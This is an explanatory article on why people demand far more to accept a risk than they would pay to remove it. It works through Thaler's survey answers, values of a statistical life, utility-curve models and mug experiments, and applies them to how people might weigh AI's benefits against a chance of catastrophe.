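# Willingness to pay versus willingness to accept in trading AI benefits against catastrophe risk

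## Paying to remove a risk and being paid to take it on

Economists put a money value on changes in risk in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain an improvement or avoid a worsening. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for a worsening or for forgoing an improvement. Standard theory predicts that the two amounts nearly match when the risk is small. In surveys and experiments, however, people usually ask for far more to take on a risk than they would pay to remove it. Most research on this gap concerns pollution, safety, medicine and consumer goods. The gap is relevant to artificial intelligence because advanced AI may bring large benefits together with some chance of catastrophe, and people can be asked either what they would give up to remove that risk or what they would require to accept it.

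### One risk, asked two ways

The economist Richard Thaler noticed the gap in the early 1970s, as a graduate student at the University of Rochester. His dissertation estimated the value of a human life in the usual way, by comparing wages across occupations with different rates of fatal accidents. According to Barberis's *Richard Thaler and the Rise of Behavioral Economics* (2018), Thaler then asked people directly how much they would pay to cut their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 1,000, and how much they would want to be paid to accept an increase of the same size. They wanted far more for the increase than they would pay for the cut.

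Thaler published the example in 1980. A typical respondent would pay $200 to remove the risk but wanted $10,000 to take it on, according to Econlib's biography *Richard H. Thaler*. His 2015 book *Misbehaving*, as summarised in a Cato Institute review, describes a version he gave his students. They imagine that they have been exposed to a rare disease and have a 1-in-1,000 chance of contracting it. The disease kills within a week, but an antidote taken now is certain to work. A typical student would pay $2,000 for the antidote. The same students would typically want $500,000 to enter a room where they would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of contracting the disease.

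Dividing WTA by WTP gives a ratio of 50 for the 1980 answers and 250 for the classroom ones. Neither ratio deserves much weight as a measurement, because both come from typical answers to hypothetical questions, given by people who faced no risk and paid no money. In a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs, which Barberis also describes, owners wanted only about twice as much to sell a mug as other participants would pay for one.

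The classroom example is still useful, because so little differs between its two halves. The disease, the odds and the student are the same. There are only two conditions a student can end up in, running the risk or not running it. Buying the antidote moves the student from danger to safety at a price, and entering the room moves the student from safety to danger for a fee. (The student who enters the room also brings the danger on by choice, which may matter to people for reasons that have nothing to do with money.)

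### Four questions

Besides the antidote and room questions, one can ask how much a person would pay to avoid the danger of this disease, or how much money they would accept to give up a protection they were due to receive.

| Question | Where the person starts | Example with the 1-in-1,000 disease | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for an improvement | At risk | What would you pay for the antidote? | WTP |
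| Pay to avoid a worsening | Safe, with exposure about to happen | What would you pay to stay out of a room you must otherwise enter? | WTP |
| Accept payment for a worsening | Safe | What would you charge to enter the room? | WTA |
| Accept payment for forgoing an improvement | At risk, with an antidote on its way | What would you charge to let your dose go to someone else? | WTA |

All four kinds of payment occur in ordinary life. A driver who buys a car with better brakes pays for an improvement, and residents who raise money to keep a hazardous plant out of their town pay to avoid a worsening. Workers in dangerous jobs receive higher wages as payment for a worsening. A worker who takes a bonus in place of promised safety equipment accepts payment for giving up an improvement.

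Someone who cared only about final outcomes would need just two prices to answer all four. The standard model, which Andersson, Hole and Svensson (2019) set out in *Valuation of Health Risks*, shows why. A person with wealth *w* survives the period with probability *p*. Expected utility, the model's measure of how well off the person is before knowing what will happen, is

EU = p · a(w) + (1 − p) · d(w)

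where a(w) is the utility of that wealth if the person lives and d(w) is its utility if the person dies. (Money can still matter to the dead in the sense that they care about their heirs.) The WTP for cutting the risk of death by a small amount ε is the payment *C* that leaves the person exactly as well off as before:

(p + ε) · a(w − C) + (1 − p − ε) · d(w − C) = EU

The WTA for raising the risk by ε is the compensation *P* that does the same in the other direction:

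(p − ε) · a(w + P) + (1 − p + ε) · d(w + P) = EU

These equations depend only on the chance of survival and the person's wealth, not on whether the person was safe beforehand. Buying the antidote and paying to stay out of the room are therefore the same choice, between safety with less money and danger with all of it, and a consistent person would pay the same for both. Charging to enter the room and charging for the dose are also the same choice, between danger with extra money and safety with the usual amount. That leaves one WTP and one WTA, which Andersson and colleagues expect to be nearly equal, and nearly proportional to ε, for the small risks that public policy usually deals with.

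### The starting point

Actual respondents do seem to care where they begin. Economists call this starting point the reference point, and people count gains and losses from it. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people normally think of relatively small outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral point, such as the status quo, rather than as states of total wealth. The antidote is a gain to a student who starts out exposed, while the room is a loss to one who starts out healthy, even though the same 1-in-1,000 chance separates the two conditions in each case.

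Environmental economists take this into account when choosing a measure. *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* states that if people judge changes against the present quality of the environment, WTP is the accurate measure of an improvement and the minimum compensation they demand is the accurate measure of a deterioration. But people may compare against something other than the present. A patient who expects the antidote tomorrow may already feel entitled to it and regard a cancelled delivery as a loss.

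Viscusi (2015), in *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment*, notes that a policy can change both what people pay and the danger they face, and that people may judge each change as a gain or loss from a starting point. He derives four possible valuations, and in experiments on water-quality policies he found that the starting point for cost had a particularly strong effect. So a question about risk can produce a gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept even if respondents care little about the starting level of risk, because they dislike paying more than they do now.

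### The value of a statistical life

Regulators compare many small risks using a single price per unit of risk, the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the money people trade for a small change in their chance of death, divided by that change. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, one of them would otherwise die, though nobody knows who. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that death, so the VSL is $10 million ($1,000 ÷ 0.0001).

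*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gets the same figure from an example in which 100,000 people each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. The guide warns that the result does not measure what a person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. The EPA has proposed dropping the term "value of a statistical life" because it can sound like a demand that people pay or be killed.

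In the model of Andersson and colleagues the VSL is what remains when ε shrinks towards zero:

VSL = [a(w) − d(w)] ÷ [p · a′(w) + (1 − p) · d′(w)]

The numerator is the utility a person loses by dying, and the denominator is the utility an extra dollar would add on average. Dividing one by the other converts the loss of utility into dollars. Richer people have a higher VSL on this formula because they lose more utility by dying and an extra dollar adds less to their utility.

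Ten million dollars is a round number for the value of a statistical life, and it is now somewhat low. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), analysts currently use $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. According to Fortune (2026), however, EPA no longer puts a dollar value on lives in its decisions on fine particles and ozone, saying the health benefits are too uncertain to quantify.

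When officials do use a VSL, they apply the same figure to WTP and WTA, treating the two as nearly equal. A 2024 memo on the U.S. Coast Guard site describes a VSL of $13.2 million as what people are willing to pay to reduce low-level risks of death, or what they demand in order to face them, "say, $132 for a risk of 1 in 100,000". Thaler's 1980 answers do not fit this practice. Paying $200 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk implies a VSL of $200,000, while charging $10,000 to take one on implies $10 million. A safety rule that costs $1 million for each death it prevents would look wasteful at the lower VSL but worthwhile at the higher one.

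The VSL also applies to a particular range of risk. EPA says its rules typically lower risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The AI risks economists have examined are often 1 percent or more, at least ten times the top of that range, and they would fall on everyone at once.

### The same questions about AI

Catastrophe risk from AI is the probability that advanced AI kills everyone or a large share of humanity. Authors differ on which of these outcomes they mean, and the difference can change their answers. People can trade money against the risk, as when a government taxes its citizens to fund safety research. They can also trade economic growth or the benefits of AI itself, such as new medicines or hours of work saved.

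With that substitution, each of the four questions has a counterpart for AI. If AI is already in use and dangerous, people can pay for an improvement by giving up some of its benefits to lower the risk. If a more dangerous system is about to arrive, they can pay to avoid a worsening by bearing the cost of stopping it. People without advanced AI can say how much better their lives would have to become before they accepted its danger, which is payment for a worsening. If a safety rule is already on its way, people can say how much extra growth they would want in return for doing without it, which is payment for forgoing an improvement.

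Respondents can also answer in a unit other than money. Bateman et al. identify eight ways to measure how people trade money against a consumption good, which differ in the reference point and in whether people answer in money or in amounts of the good. In experiments with two ordinary goods, answers differed between methods broadly as loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain) predicts. For AI, the other unit is probability. An interviewer can fix the benefits and ask for a risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which the person still judges those benefits worth taking. The definition specifies a one-time probability because yearly risks accumulate. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 1 in 3 over forty years.

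A cutoff is the highest risk a person would accept for a given compensation, while the usual WTA question has them name the compensation they would need for a given risk. Someone who demands a lot of compensation per unit of risk will therefore name a low cutoff.

"What would you give up to make AI safer?" and "What risk would you take to get AI's benefits?" have different starting points. The first question starts in a world that already has AI's benefits and danger, so giving up benefits is a loss and added safety is a gain. The second starts in a world with neither, so the benefits are a gain and the danger is a loss. If losses weigh more heavily than gains, people should tolerate more danger when asked the first question, because they would be reluctant to give up benefits they already have. The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones has worked on both questions. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023),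 he starts from today's level of consumption and works out what chance of extinction faster growth could justify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, he takes the danger as given and works out what people should pay to reduce it.

Thaler's 1980 figures show how this gap could affect decisions about AI. Suppose an AI service is worth $1,000 a year to its user, and assume for illustration that the 1980 prices apply in proportion to other small risks. A user who already has the service, and would pay $200 to remove each 1-in-1,000 risk of death, would give it up only if its yearly risk of death were above 5 in 1,000. The same person without the service, who would demand $10,000 to accept each 1-in-1,000 risk, would adopt it only if the yearly risk were below 1 in 10,000. At any risk between those levels, such as 1 in 1,000, she would keep the service if she already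 had it and refuse it if she didn't, even though the technology is the same.

If public attitudes to AI catastrophe follow a similar pattern, a survey's wording or an economist's choice of model can determine whether a risk counts as acceptable. People might accept a danger when a poll asks about giving up benefits to remove it, but reject the same danger when a poll asks about taking it on. No study appears to have put both questions to comparable groups, so the evidence has to come from economic models, valuations of existing AI tools and polls that asked only one of them. It is also unclear how much of any gap would be a mistake, because a perfectly consistent person can answer the two questions differently when the danger is large. The part of the gap that consistent preferences explain needs to be separated from the part that psychology explains.

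## How far apart the two answers are for a consistent chooser

A consistent chooser, whose preferences don't depend on where she started, can still demand much more to accept a risk than she would pay to avoid it. Paying leaves her poorer and compensation leaves her richer, and an extra dollar does less for her the richer she is. The gap is small when the risk is small, because the sums are small too, but it is large when the risk is several percent.

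### Small changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Willig worked out how far apart WTP and WTA can be when a price changes. Suppose the price of heating falls, and a household with an income of $50,000 gains something worth about $500 to it. The household would pay slightly less than $500 to get the lower price, and would want slightly more than $500 to do without it. Willig's approximation for the difference is

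(WTA − WTP) ÷ gain ≈ η × (gain ÷ income)

where η, the income elasticity, is the percentage by which demand for the good rises when income rises by 1 percent. With η = 1 the two answers differ by 1 percent of the gain, or $5. The gap widens as the elasticity rises and as the gain becomes a larger share of income, as Glick et al. note in a critique of this way of measuring welfare. For most things households buy, neither number is large, and economists came to expect WTP and WTA to differ by only a few percent.

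### When money cannot replace what is lost

Willig's formula is about prices. But nobody chooses how much clean air to buy, or how much protection from an epidemic. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that for goods of this sort the gap also depends on how well the things money buys can stand in for the good. He divides the income elasticity by a measure of substitution, σ:

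(WTA − WTP) ÷ gain ≈ (η ÷ σ) × (gain ÷ income)

Suppose a household's well is about to go bad, and the household could buy identical water for $300 a year. It would pay up to that much to protect the well, and the same amount would fully compensate it for losing the well. Purchased water is a perfect substitute, so σ is infinite and WTP equals WTA. Eyesight has few substitutes that money can buy. A person can pay at most everything she owns to keep her sight, but nothing limits what she might ask for giving it up. As σ falls towards zero, WTP stays finite but WTA can become infinite.

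People take dangerous jobs for higher pay, so money can substitute for some safety. But Amiran and Hagen (2003) showed in *Willingness To Pay and Willingness To Accept* that this does not guarantee that WTA is finite. A person may readily trade small amounts of a good for money and still have a floor, a level of the good below which no amount of purchases would make up for the loss. For example, someone who accepts an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death for a higher wage can still refuse any sum for a 1-in-5 chance. The level of the floor depends on how much extra consumption can benefit the person.

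### A utility curve for survival

Jones uses a utility function that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is yearly consumption, in units of the present US average, about $40,000. The exponent γ (gamma) controls how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 0 every dollar counts the same, while with γ = 2 a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which has a utility of 0. Without it, any γ above 1 would make every life come out worse than death, because the other term is then negative.

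To set ū, Jones starts from the value of a statistical life. A VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left works out at $250,000 for each year of life, or about six years' consumption. With γ = 2 the function becomes ū − 1/c. At c = 1, a small change in consumption changes utility by the same amount, so a year of life worth six years' consumption must have a utility of 6. That makes ū equal to 7:

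u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5. Multiplying it by ten gives 6.9, and no amount of consumption gives 7. Economists call the assumption that extra consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling "bounded utility". The curve is much steeper below today's level, where halving consumption lowers utility from 6 to 5, twice the gain from doubling it.

The formula scores death as 0 however much money the person leaves behind, so it ignores heirs. This omission matters for one person's death, but less for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

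### The two answers worked out

Suppose a person faces a one-time chance δ (delta) of dying now. If she survives, any change in her consumption lasts for the rest of her life. Her WTA is the permanent raise A that makes running the risk exactly as good as being safe:

(1 − δ) · u(1 + A) = u(1)

Her WTP is the permanent cut P that makes safety exactly as good as running the risk:

u(1 − P) = (1 − δ) · u(1)

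With a 10 percent risk, her present consumption gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. She would have the same utility in safety if 7 − 1/c were 5.4, which happens at c = 0.625, so she would give up as much as 37.5 percent of her consumption to remove the risk. To accept the risk willingly, she would need an expected utility of at least 6. With a 90 percent chance of survival, that requires a life with a utility of 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.67, which takes a consumption of 3. Her consumption would have to triple, an increase of 200 percent.

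For any risk, the equations give A = 6δ ÷ (1 − 7δ) and P = 6δ ÷ (1 + 6δ). The last column of the table shows what she would pay or charge if the price per unit of risk were always the same as it is for a tiny risk.

| One-time risk of death | WTA (permanent raise) | WTP (permanent cut) | WTA/WTP ratio | Small-risk price × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 1.01 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 5.7% | 1.1 | 6% |
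| 5% | 46% | 23% | 2 | 30% |
| 10% | 200% | 37.5% | 5.3 | 60% |
| 14% | 4,200% | 46% | 92 | 84% |
| 20% | No amount is enough | 55% | Infinite | 120% |

Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would need about $18,500 more a year to accept a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and would give up about $9,200 a year to avoid it. For a 10 percent risk, the figures are $80,000 and $15,000.

Hanemann's approximation works for small stakes, but a 10 percent chance of death is too large for it. On this curve, the price of survival rises by about 2.2 percent when consumption rises by 1 percent, and that figure replaces η ÷ σ in the formula. At a 1 percent risk, the formula predicts a gap of 0.78 percentage points, close to the true gap of 0.79. At a 10 percent risk, it predicts 78 points, less than half the true gap of 162.5.

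A second offer would show that this kind of gap involves no attachment to the starting point. Suppose she has accepted the 10 percent risk in return for tripled consumption, and before anything happens someone offers to remove the danger if she gives back the whole raise. She would be indifferent. She would now pay 200 percent of her original consumption for the same safety that was worth only 37.5 percent to her before the raise, simply because she is richer. A person whose gap came from loss aversion would resist giving back the raise, just as she had resisted taking on the danger.

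### Where compensation runs out

No raise is enough if the risk of death is above 1 in 7 (about 14.3 percent). Survivors' utility can never exceed 7, however much they consume, so a gamble with a 20 percent chance of death is worth less than 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, while safety with today's consumption is worth 6. At a risk of exactly 1 in 7, the gamble would equal safety only with infinite consumption.

WTP rises steadily with the risk, with no such break. Someone facing certain death would pay 86 percent of her consumption to escape it. She would pay no more than that because in this formula life on one-seventh of today's consumption has a utility of 0, the same as death.

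The ceiling on WTA comes from the ceiling on utility. With γ = 1, utility is u(c) = ū + log c, where log is the natural logarithm. This curve also flattens as consumption rises, but it has no upper limit. If a year of life is still worth six years' consumption, ū equals 6. For a 10 percent risk, WTA is then 95 percent of consumption and WTP is 45 percent, a ratio of about 2 instead of 5.3. Some finite rise in consumption would now compensate her for any risk short of certain death. At 20 percent, she would want her consumption to rise to about four and a half times its current level. For a coin toss between life and death, she would want about 400 times its current level, or $16 million a year. Real people might refuse that bet, which would be a reason to question log utility.

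### Howard's pills

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, had reached similar results in 1980 with a different curve. His paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), describes two hypothetical pills. A person receives a payment for taking the black pill, which has some probability of killing them instantly and painlessly. The white pill, which they would have to buy, removes a risk of death they already face.

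Howard worked out the answers for a 25-year-old man who consumes $20,000 a year beyond bare survival and can expect to live another 46.2 years. The man is cautious enough about money to be roughly indifferent between his present consumption and an even chance of consuming $17,000 or $26,000 a year. He would need $243 to swallow a black pill with a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which puts his VSL at $2.43 million. His price rises in proportion to the risk up to about 1 in 100, then rises faster and becomes infinite at 10.3 percent, so no sum would persuade him to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers.

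The amount he would pay for the white pill levels off. Even to escape certain death, he could pay at most $363,000, the price of an annuity that pays $20,000 a year for the rest of his life. That is less than a sixth of his VSL.

Howard used the two pills to show that a person can refuse every offer for his life and still be limited in what he can spend to save it. He was answering the familiar complaint that putting a finite value on life must be wrong because hardly anyone would sell their life for a finite sum. People who make this complaint treat WTA at a risk of 100 percent as the only measure of what a life is worth.

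Howard also priced risks that recur every year. For an added 250-in-a-million chance of death each year, roughly the risk from cars in the United States at the time, the man would want $13,000 now or $700 a year. He would accept $212,000 to double his yearly chance of death, which some people considered equivalent to heavy smoking and which would shorten his life expectancy by 7.8 years. But no amount of money would persuade him to accept a 10.3 percent chance of dying at once, even though it would shorten his life expectancy by less than five years on average. The years lost to smoking come mostly from old age, while the black pill can take his whole life at 25, and Howard's curve makes the man strongly averse to losing everything. So for a large danger, expected years lost are a poor guide to the compensation a person would need.

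### Multiplying the value of a statistical life by a large risk

Multiplying the VSL by the risk gives the wrong answer when the risk is large. For the 10 percent risk in the table, it gives 60 percent of consumption, well above the 37.5 percent she would pay and well below the 200 percent she would charge. For a 20 percent risk, it implies that she would pay more than her entire consumption.

Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, describe two reasons why willingness to pay stops being proportional to the size of a risk reduction when the reduction is large. The first is that each payment leaves less money for the next, so people pay less for each further unit of safety. The second is that someone who will probably die has little reason to save money, which economists call the dead-anyway effect.

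A version of Russian roulette from Zeckhauser and Viscusi illustrates the dead-anyway effect. A rational player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, though each change removes a 1-in-6 chance of death. On the curve with γ = 2, the player would give up 75 percent of her consumption to go from five bullets to four, about 55 percent to go from two to one, and 50 percent to remove the last bullet. Multiplying the VSL by one-sixth gives 100 percent in all three cases.

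Smith and Keeney (2005), in *Your Money or Your Life*, show in dollars where the multiplication starts to fail. In their example, Jack, a 30-year-old professor who earns $60,000 a year, faces an extra risk of dying ten years from now. His VSL for that risk is $6.435 million.

| Extra risk of death in ten years | Jack's WTA | Jack's WTP | VSL × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,494 | $6,381 | $6,435 |
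| 1 in 100 | $71,001 | $59,498 | $64,350 |
| Above 5.7% | No amount is enough | At most about $1.1 million | More than $366,000 |

At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the multiplication is off by about 1 percent in each direction, and at 1 in 100 by 8 or 9 percent. At 5.7 percent it still gives about $367,000, although no payment would be enough at that risk.

Jack reaches his limit sooner than Howard's young man because he has little left to gain from money. In Smith and Keeney's units, his limited wealth takes away the equivalent of about two of the 44 years of healthy life he can expect, so even unlimited wealth could give him only those two years. If he died in ten years, he would lose roughly 34, and a 5.7 percent chance of that is an expected loss of about two years, as much as unlimited wealth could give him.

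### How much depends on the curve

All these numbers depend on an assumed utility curve, and the evidence covers only part of that curve. The VSL measures how people trade money for safety at their current consumption. It does not measure how their well-being would change if their consumption tripled, let alone rose by a factor of 43, as the 14 percent row of the table requires, so that part of the curve comes from the formula. The next table shows how much the choice of curve matters, using four curves that all make a year of life today worth six years' consumption.

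| Curve | 5% risk: WTA against WTP | 10% risk: WTA against WTP | Risk at which no sum is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (γ = 0) | 32% against 30% | 67% against 60% | Only certain death |
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 37% against 26% | 95% against 45% | Only certain death |
| γ = 2 | 46% against 23% | 200% against 37.5% | 1 in 7 |
| γ = 3 | 65% against 21% | No amount against 33% | 1 in 13 |

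WTA is larger than WTP on all of these curves, and on any other curve where extra consumption never gains value as people get richer. Compensation has to make up for the chance that she dies and never enjoys it, so it must add more utility than the payment takes away. It must also do this where the curve is flatter. On a straight line, only the first effect is present, and the gap at 10 percent is small. Nearly all of the gap on the other curves comes from extra consumption losing value as she gets richer.

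WTP is also fairly stable. For a 10 percent risk, it ranges from 33 to 60 percent of consumption. It depends on levels of consumption that economists can observe: a person who gives up 37.5 percent of $40,000 has $25,000 a year left, and many people live on that. WTA for the same risk ranges from 67 percent to infinity. The objection is weaker for a 5 percent risk, because even on the steepest of these curves she would need only $66,000 a year to accept the risk, an ordinary income in a rich country.

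The point at which no sum is enough is the least secure number. If v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and γ is above 1, it comes at a risk of

1 ÷ [1 + v · (γ − 1)]

With v = 6 and γ = 2, the limit is 1 in 7. With γ = 1.5, it would be 1 in 4. With the $14.2 million VSL that the U.S. Department of Transportation now applies and consumption still at $40,000, v would be about 9 and the limit, for γ = 2, about 1 in 10.

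Even v is uncertain. Much of the evidence on the VSL comes from surveys, and Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite a review of 405 VSL studies in which fewer than 20 percent found that people's payments varied at all with the size of the risk reduction. The models are also sensitive to attitudes to money. When Smith and Keeney raised Jack's tolerance for swings in his yearly consumption from $5,000 to $20,000, the value he placed on an extra healthy year fell from $1.6 million to $90,000.

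Three models with different formulas put the limit at 5.7, 10.3 and 14.3 percent, but the modellers chose curves with a ceiling in all three cases, so some limit was bound to appear. People's refusal to play Russian roulette for money would be better evidence for a ceiling, except that loss aversion could also explain it. Survivors could also gain more than these curves allow if greater wealth brought longer lives as well as more consumption.

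The curves also seem to set the utility of poor lives too low. With γ = 2, a life on $5,700 a year is no better than death, and with γ = 3, neither is a life on $11,000. A great many people live on less and want to go on living. One reply is that a single formula need not fit every level of consumption. WTA depends only on the curve above today's consumption, so correcting the curve for poor lives could leave WTA unchanged, though it would change what people would pay to escape very large risks.

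This uncertainty doesn't help explain why Thaler's students wanted 250 times as much to enter the room as they would pay for the antidote. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, all four curves and Smith and Keeney's model put WTA within about 2 percent of WTP. A shortage of cash might limit what a student would pay, but it would hardly raise the price of entering the room to $500,000. If a survey found people demanding five times as much to accept a 10 percent risk as they would pay to remove it, they might simply be consistent, but a ratio of 250 at a risk of 1 in 1,000 needs some other explanation.

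## Why people ask for more than that

People also ask for more to sell a coffee mug, a pen or a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy one. These goods are so cheap that buying or selling one hardly changes anyone's wealth, so a person with consistent preferences would show almost no gap between the two prices. Experimenters can hand the goods out at random and carry out real trades, and much of what economists know about the causes of the gap comes from these experiments.

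### Mugs and tokens

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, set up small markets in university classrooms. In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students began by trading tokens. Half of them owned a token and the other half could buy one. Each student's form stated how much cash the experimenters would pay that student for a token, and this amount varied. The students marked the prices at which they would trade, and the experimenters found the price that matched supply with demand. Since owners and buyers had a similar spread of values, about 11 of the 22 tokens should have changed hands in each round. The students made 12, 11 and 10 trades in the three rounds.

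The experimenters then gave every second student a mug that sold for $6 at the university bookstore, and ran the same kind of market for mugs. Again 11 trades should have taken place in each of the four rounds, but the students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The students knew that one round would count for real, and the two prices didn't converge with practice.

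Bargaining habits cannot easily explain this, because the same students had traded tokens under the same rules without any gap. Attempts to influence the price don't explain it either. In a later experiment with 59 students, the experimenters drew the price at random, so no answer could affect it, and the medians were still $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

Income effects are far too small to explain the gap between what sellers ask and what buyers offer. By Willig's formula, a $6 mug would produce a gap of less than a cent for a student living on $10,000 a year. The bookstore also sold identical mugs, so the lack of substitutes that Hanemann studied doesn't explain it either. To test for income effects directly, Kahneman and colleagues added a third group, the choosers, who were asked at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers both go home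 with either a mug or the money, yet the median seller wanted $7.12 for a mug, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. When the experimenters repeated this at another university and left the price tags on the mugs, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

Income effects had already come up in a 1975 law class described in *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1993). The professor, Robert Ellickson, asked his students how little they would take for their old torts casebook, with their own notes in the margins, and then how much they would pay to get the same book back from the lost-and-found. Most wanted much more to sell it than they would pay to recover it. Spitzer, a student in the class, shouted "Wealth effects" from the back, and Ellickson replied that these were probably too small to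 explain the difference.

### Giving losses more weight

Thaler called the extra value that people put on what they own the endowment effect, and Kahneman and colleagues explain it by loss aversion. Let G be the value of the mug in dollars to a chooser, who loses nothing either way, and let λ (lambda) be the weight that people put on a loss compared with an equal gain. A seller gains money and loses the mug, so the lowest acceptable price is

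WTA = λ × G

A buyer gains the mug and loses money, which now carries the extra weight. The highest acceptable price satisfies λ × WTP = G, so

WTP = G ÷ λ

Dividing the first price by the second gives

WTA ÷ WTP = λ²

With λ = 2, a seller asks for four times as much as a buyer would pay. If paying does not feel like a loss, the buyer offers the full G and the seller asks for only λ = 2 times as much.

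Comparing sellers and buyers with choosers lets us estimate each weight separately. In the first experiment with choosers, sellers asked 2.3 times as much as choosers, and choosers valued the mug only 1.1 times as highly as buyers. On this model, giving up a mug felt like a loss but spending a few dollars hardly did. In the second experiment, the ratios were 2 and 1.75, so spending money seems to have felt like a loss as well.

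The same arithmetic applies when people trade a benefit against a risk. Suppose a benefit is worth a 2 percent risk to someone who gives losses no extra weight. With λ = 2, a person without the benefit counts the risk double and will accept at most a 1 percent risk to get it. A person who already has the benefit and its risk counts the benefit double and will give it up only to remove a risk of at least 4 percent. At any risk between 1 and 4 percent, people stay with what they have. If giving up the benefit does not feel like a loss, the upper threshold falls to 2 percent and the lower one stays at 1 percent.

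Loss aversion of this size is not enough to explain Thaler's classroom answers. A ratio of 50 would require a λ of about 7, and a ratio of 250 a λ of about 16.

When the risk is large, loss aversion comes on top of the gap that a consistent chooser would show. Take the same utility curve as before, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, with death at 0. A person who accepts a risk δ in return for a raise A gains utility if she lives and loses everything if she dies. She breaks even when

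(1 − δ) · [u(1 + A) − u(1)] = λ · δ · u(1)

A person who gives up a share P of her consumption to remove the risk loses by it if she would have lived anyway, and gains a life if she would have died:

λ · (1 − δ) · [u(1) − u(1 − P)] = δ · u(1 − P)

With λ = 1, these equations give the consistent chooser's answers. With λ = 2, they give the following.

| One-time risk of death | WTA (permanent raise) | WTP (permanent cut) | WTA/WTP ratio | Ratio for a consistent chooser |
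|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 4.1 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 14% | 2.9% | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 171% | 13% | 13 | 2 |
| 10% | No amount is enough | 24% | Infinite | 5.3 |

At a risk of 5 percent, loss aversion raises the ratio to 13, which is more than the 8 you would get by multiplying the consistent ratio of 2 by λ². This is because a loss-averse person needs a larger gain in utility and has to get it from the flatter part of the curve, where each extra dollar adds less. The risk at which no raise is enough also falls, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 13.

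All this assumes that λ stays the same however large the stakes are. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) shows that the gap closes as a transaction grows only if λ approaches 1. The paper assumes this can happen as transactions become "familiar, large, or market-like", but it is purely theoretical and does not test whether λ falls in practice. An AI catastrophe would be large, but not familiar or market-like.

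### Do loss-averse people have larger gaps?

If loss aversion causes the gap, people who are more loss averse should have larger gaps. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, using four representative surveys of American adults (4,000 people in total). Each person both bought and sold lottery tickets, such as one with an even chance of paying about $10 or nothing, and some of their choices counted for real money. The researchers used lottery tickets instead of mugs because people might weigh losing a mug differently from losing money. With tickets, both sides of the trade are in money, so the same λ should apply to the gap and to gambles.

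They measured loss aversion over gambles in three ways. First, they estimated λ from ten choices between gambles and sure amounts, selecting each choice based on the person's earlier answers. Second, they found the largest possible loss people would accept in a coin toss with a fixed possible gain. Third, they found the sure amount that people considered as good as a coin toss between a gain and a loss of the same size.

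The gap itself appeared clearly. On average people asked for 90 percent of a ticket's expected value when selling and offered 68 percent when buying. About 58 percent of them asked for more than they offered, though 30 percent did the opposite. The average ratio was about 2, and the median only 1.18. (For tickets like these, loss aversion does not always predict a ratio of λ². A buyer whose ticket wins sees a smaller gain instead of a loss, and in one of the theories the researchers review, the ratio is then just λ.)

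But people who were more loss averse did not have larger gaps. The first two measures had coefficients of −0.03 and −0.07 with the WTA/WTP ratio, neither distinguishable from zero. The third had a coefficient of −0.40, so people who looked more loss averse on that measure had smaller gaps. Careless answers probably don't explain these results, because people answered similar questions consistently and the researchers corrected for measurement error.

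Other samples have given different results. Chapman and colleagues found hints of a positive relationship among people in the top 5 percent on a short intelligence test and among University of Pittsburgh students. They also cite a positive relationship among Brown University students, another in a German sample that traded a physical object, and no relationship in a representative German sample. The most direct test in the general population still went against loss aversion, the most popular explanation, but loss aversion may matter for some people or some goods. It may also matter more for safety than for ten-dollar gambles, but these surveys could not test that.

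In the surveys, what a person would pay for a ticket also barely predicted what the same person would accept for it. The correlation between the two was −0.11 after correcting for measurement error. If people had one value for the ticket and marked it up when selling, those who offered more would also have asked for more.

Lunn and Lunn found another pattern that loss aversion does not predict. In a mug-type experiment, people who placed a lower value on the good raised their selling price by a larger proportion, and people who placed a higher value on it cut their buying price by a larger proportion. If everyone had the same λ, these proportions would not vary between people. Lunn and Lunn suggest that people follow habits from real trading, where another buyer or seller may soon offer a better price.

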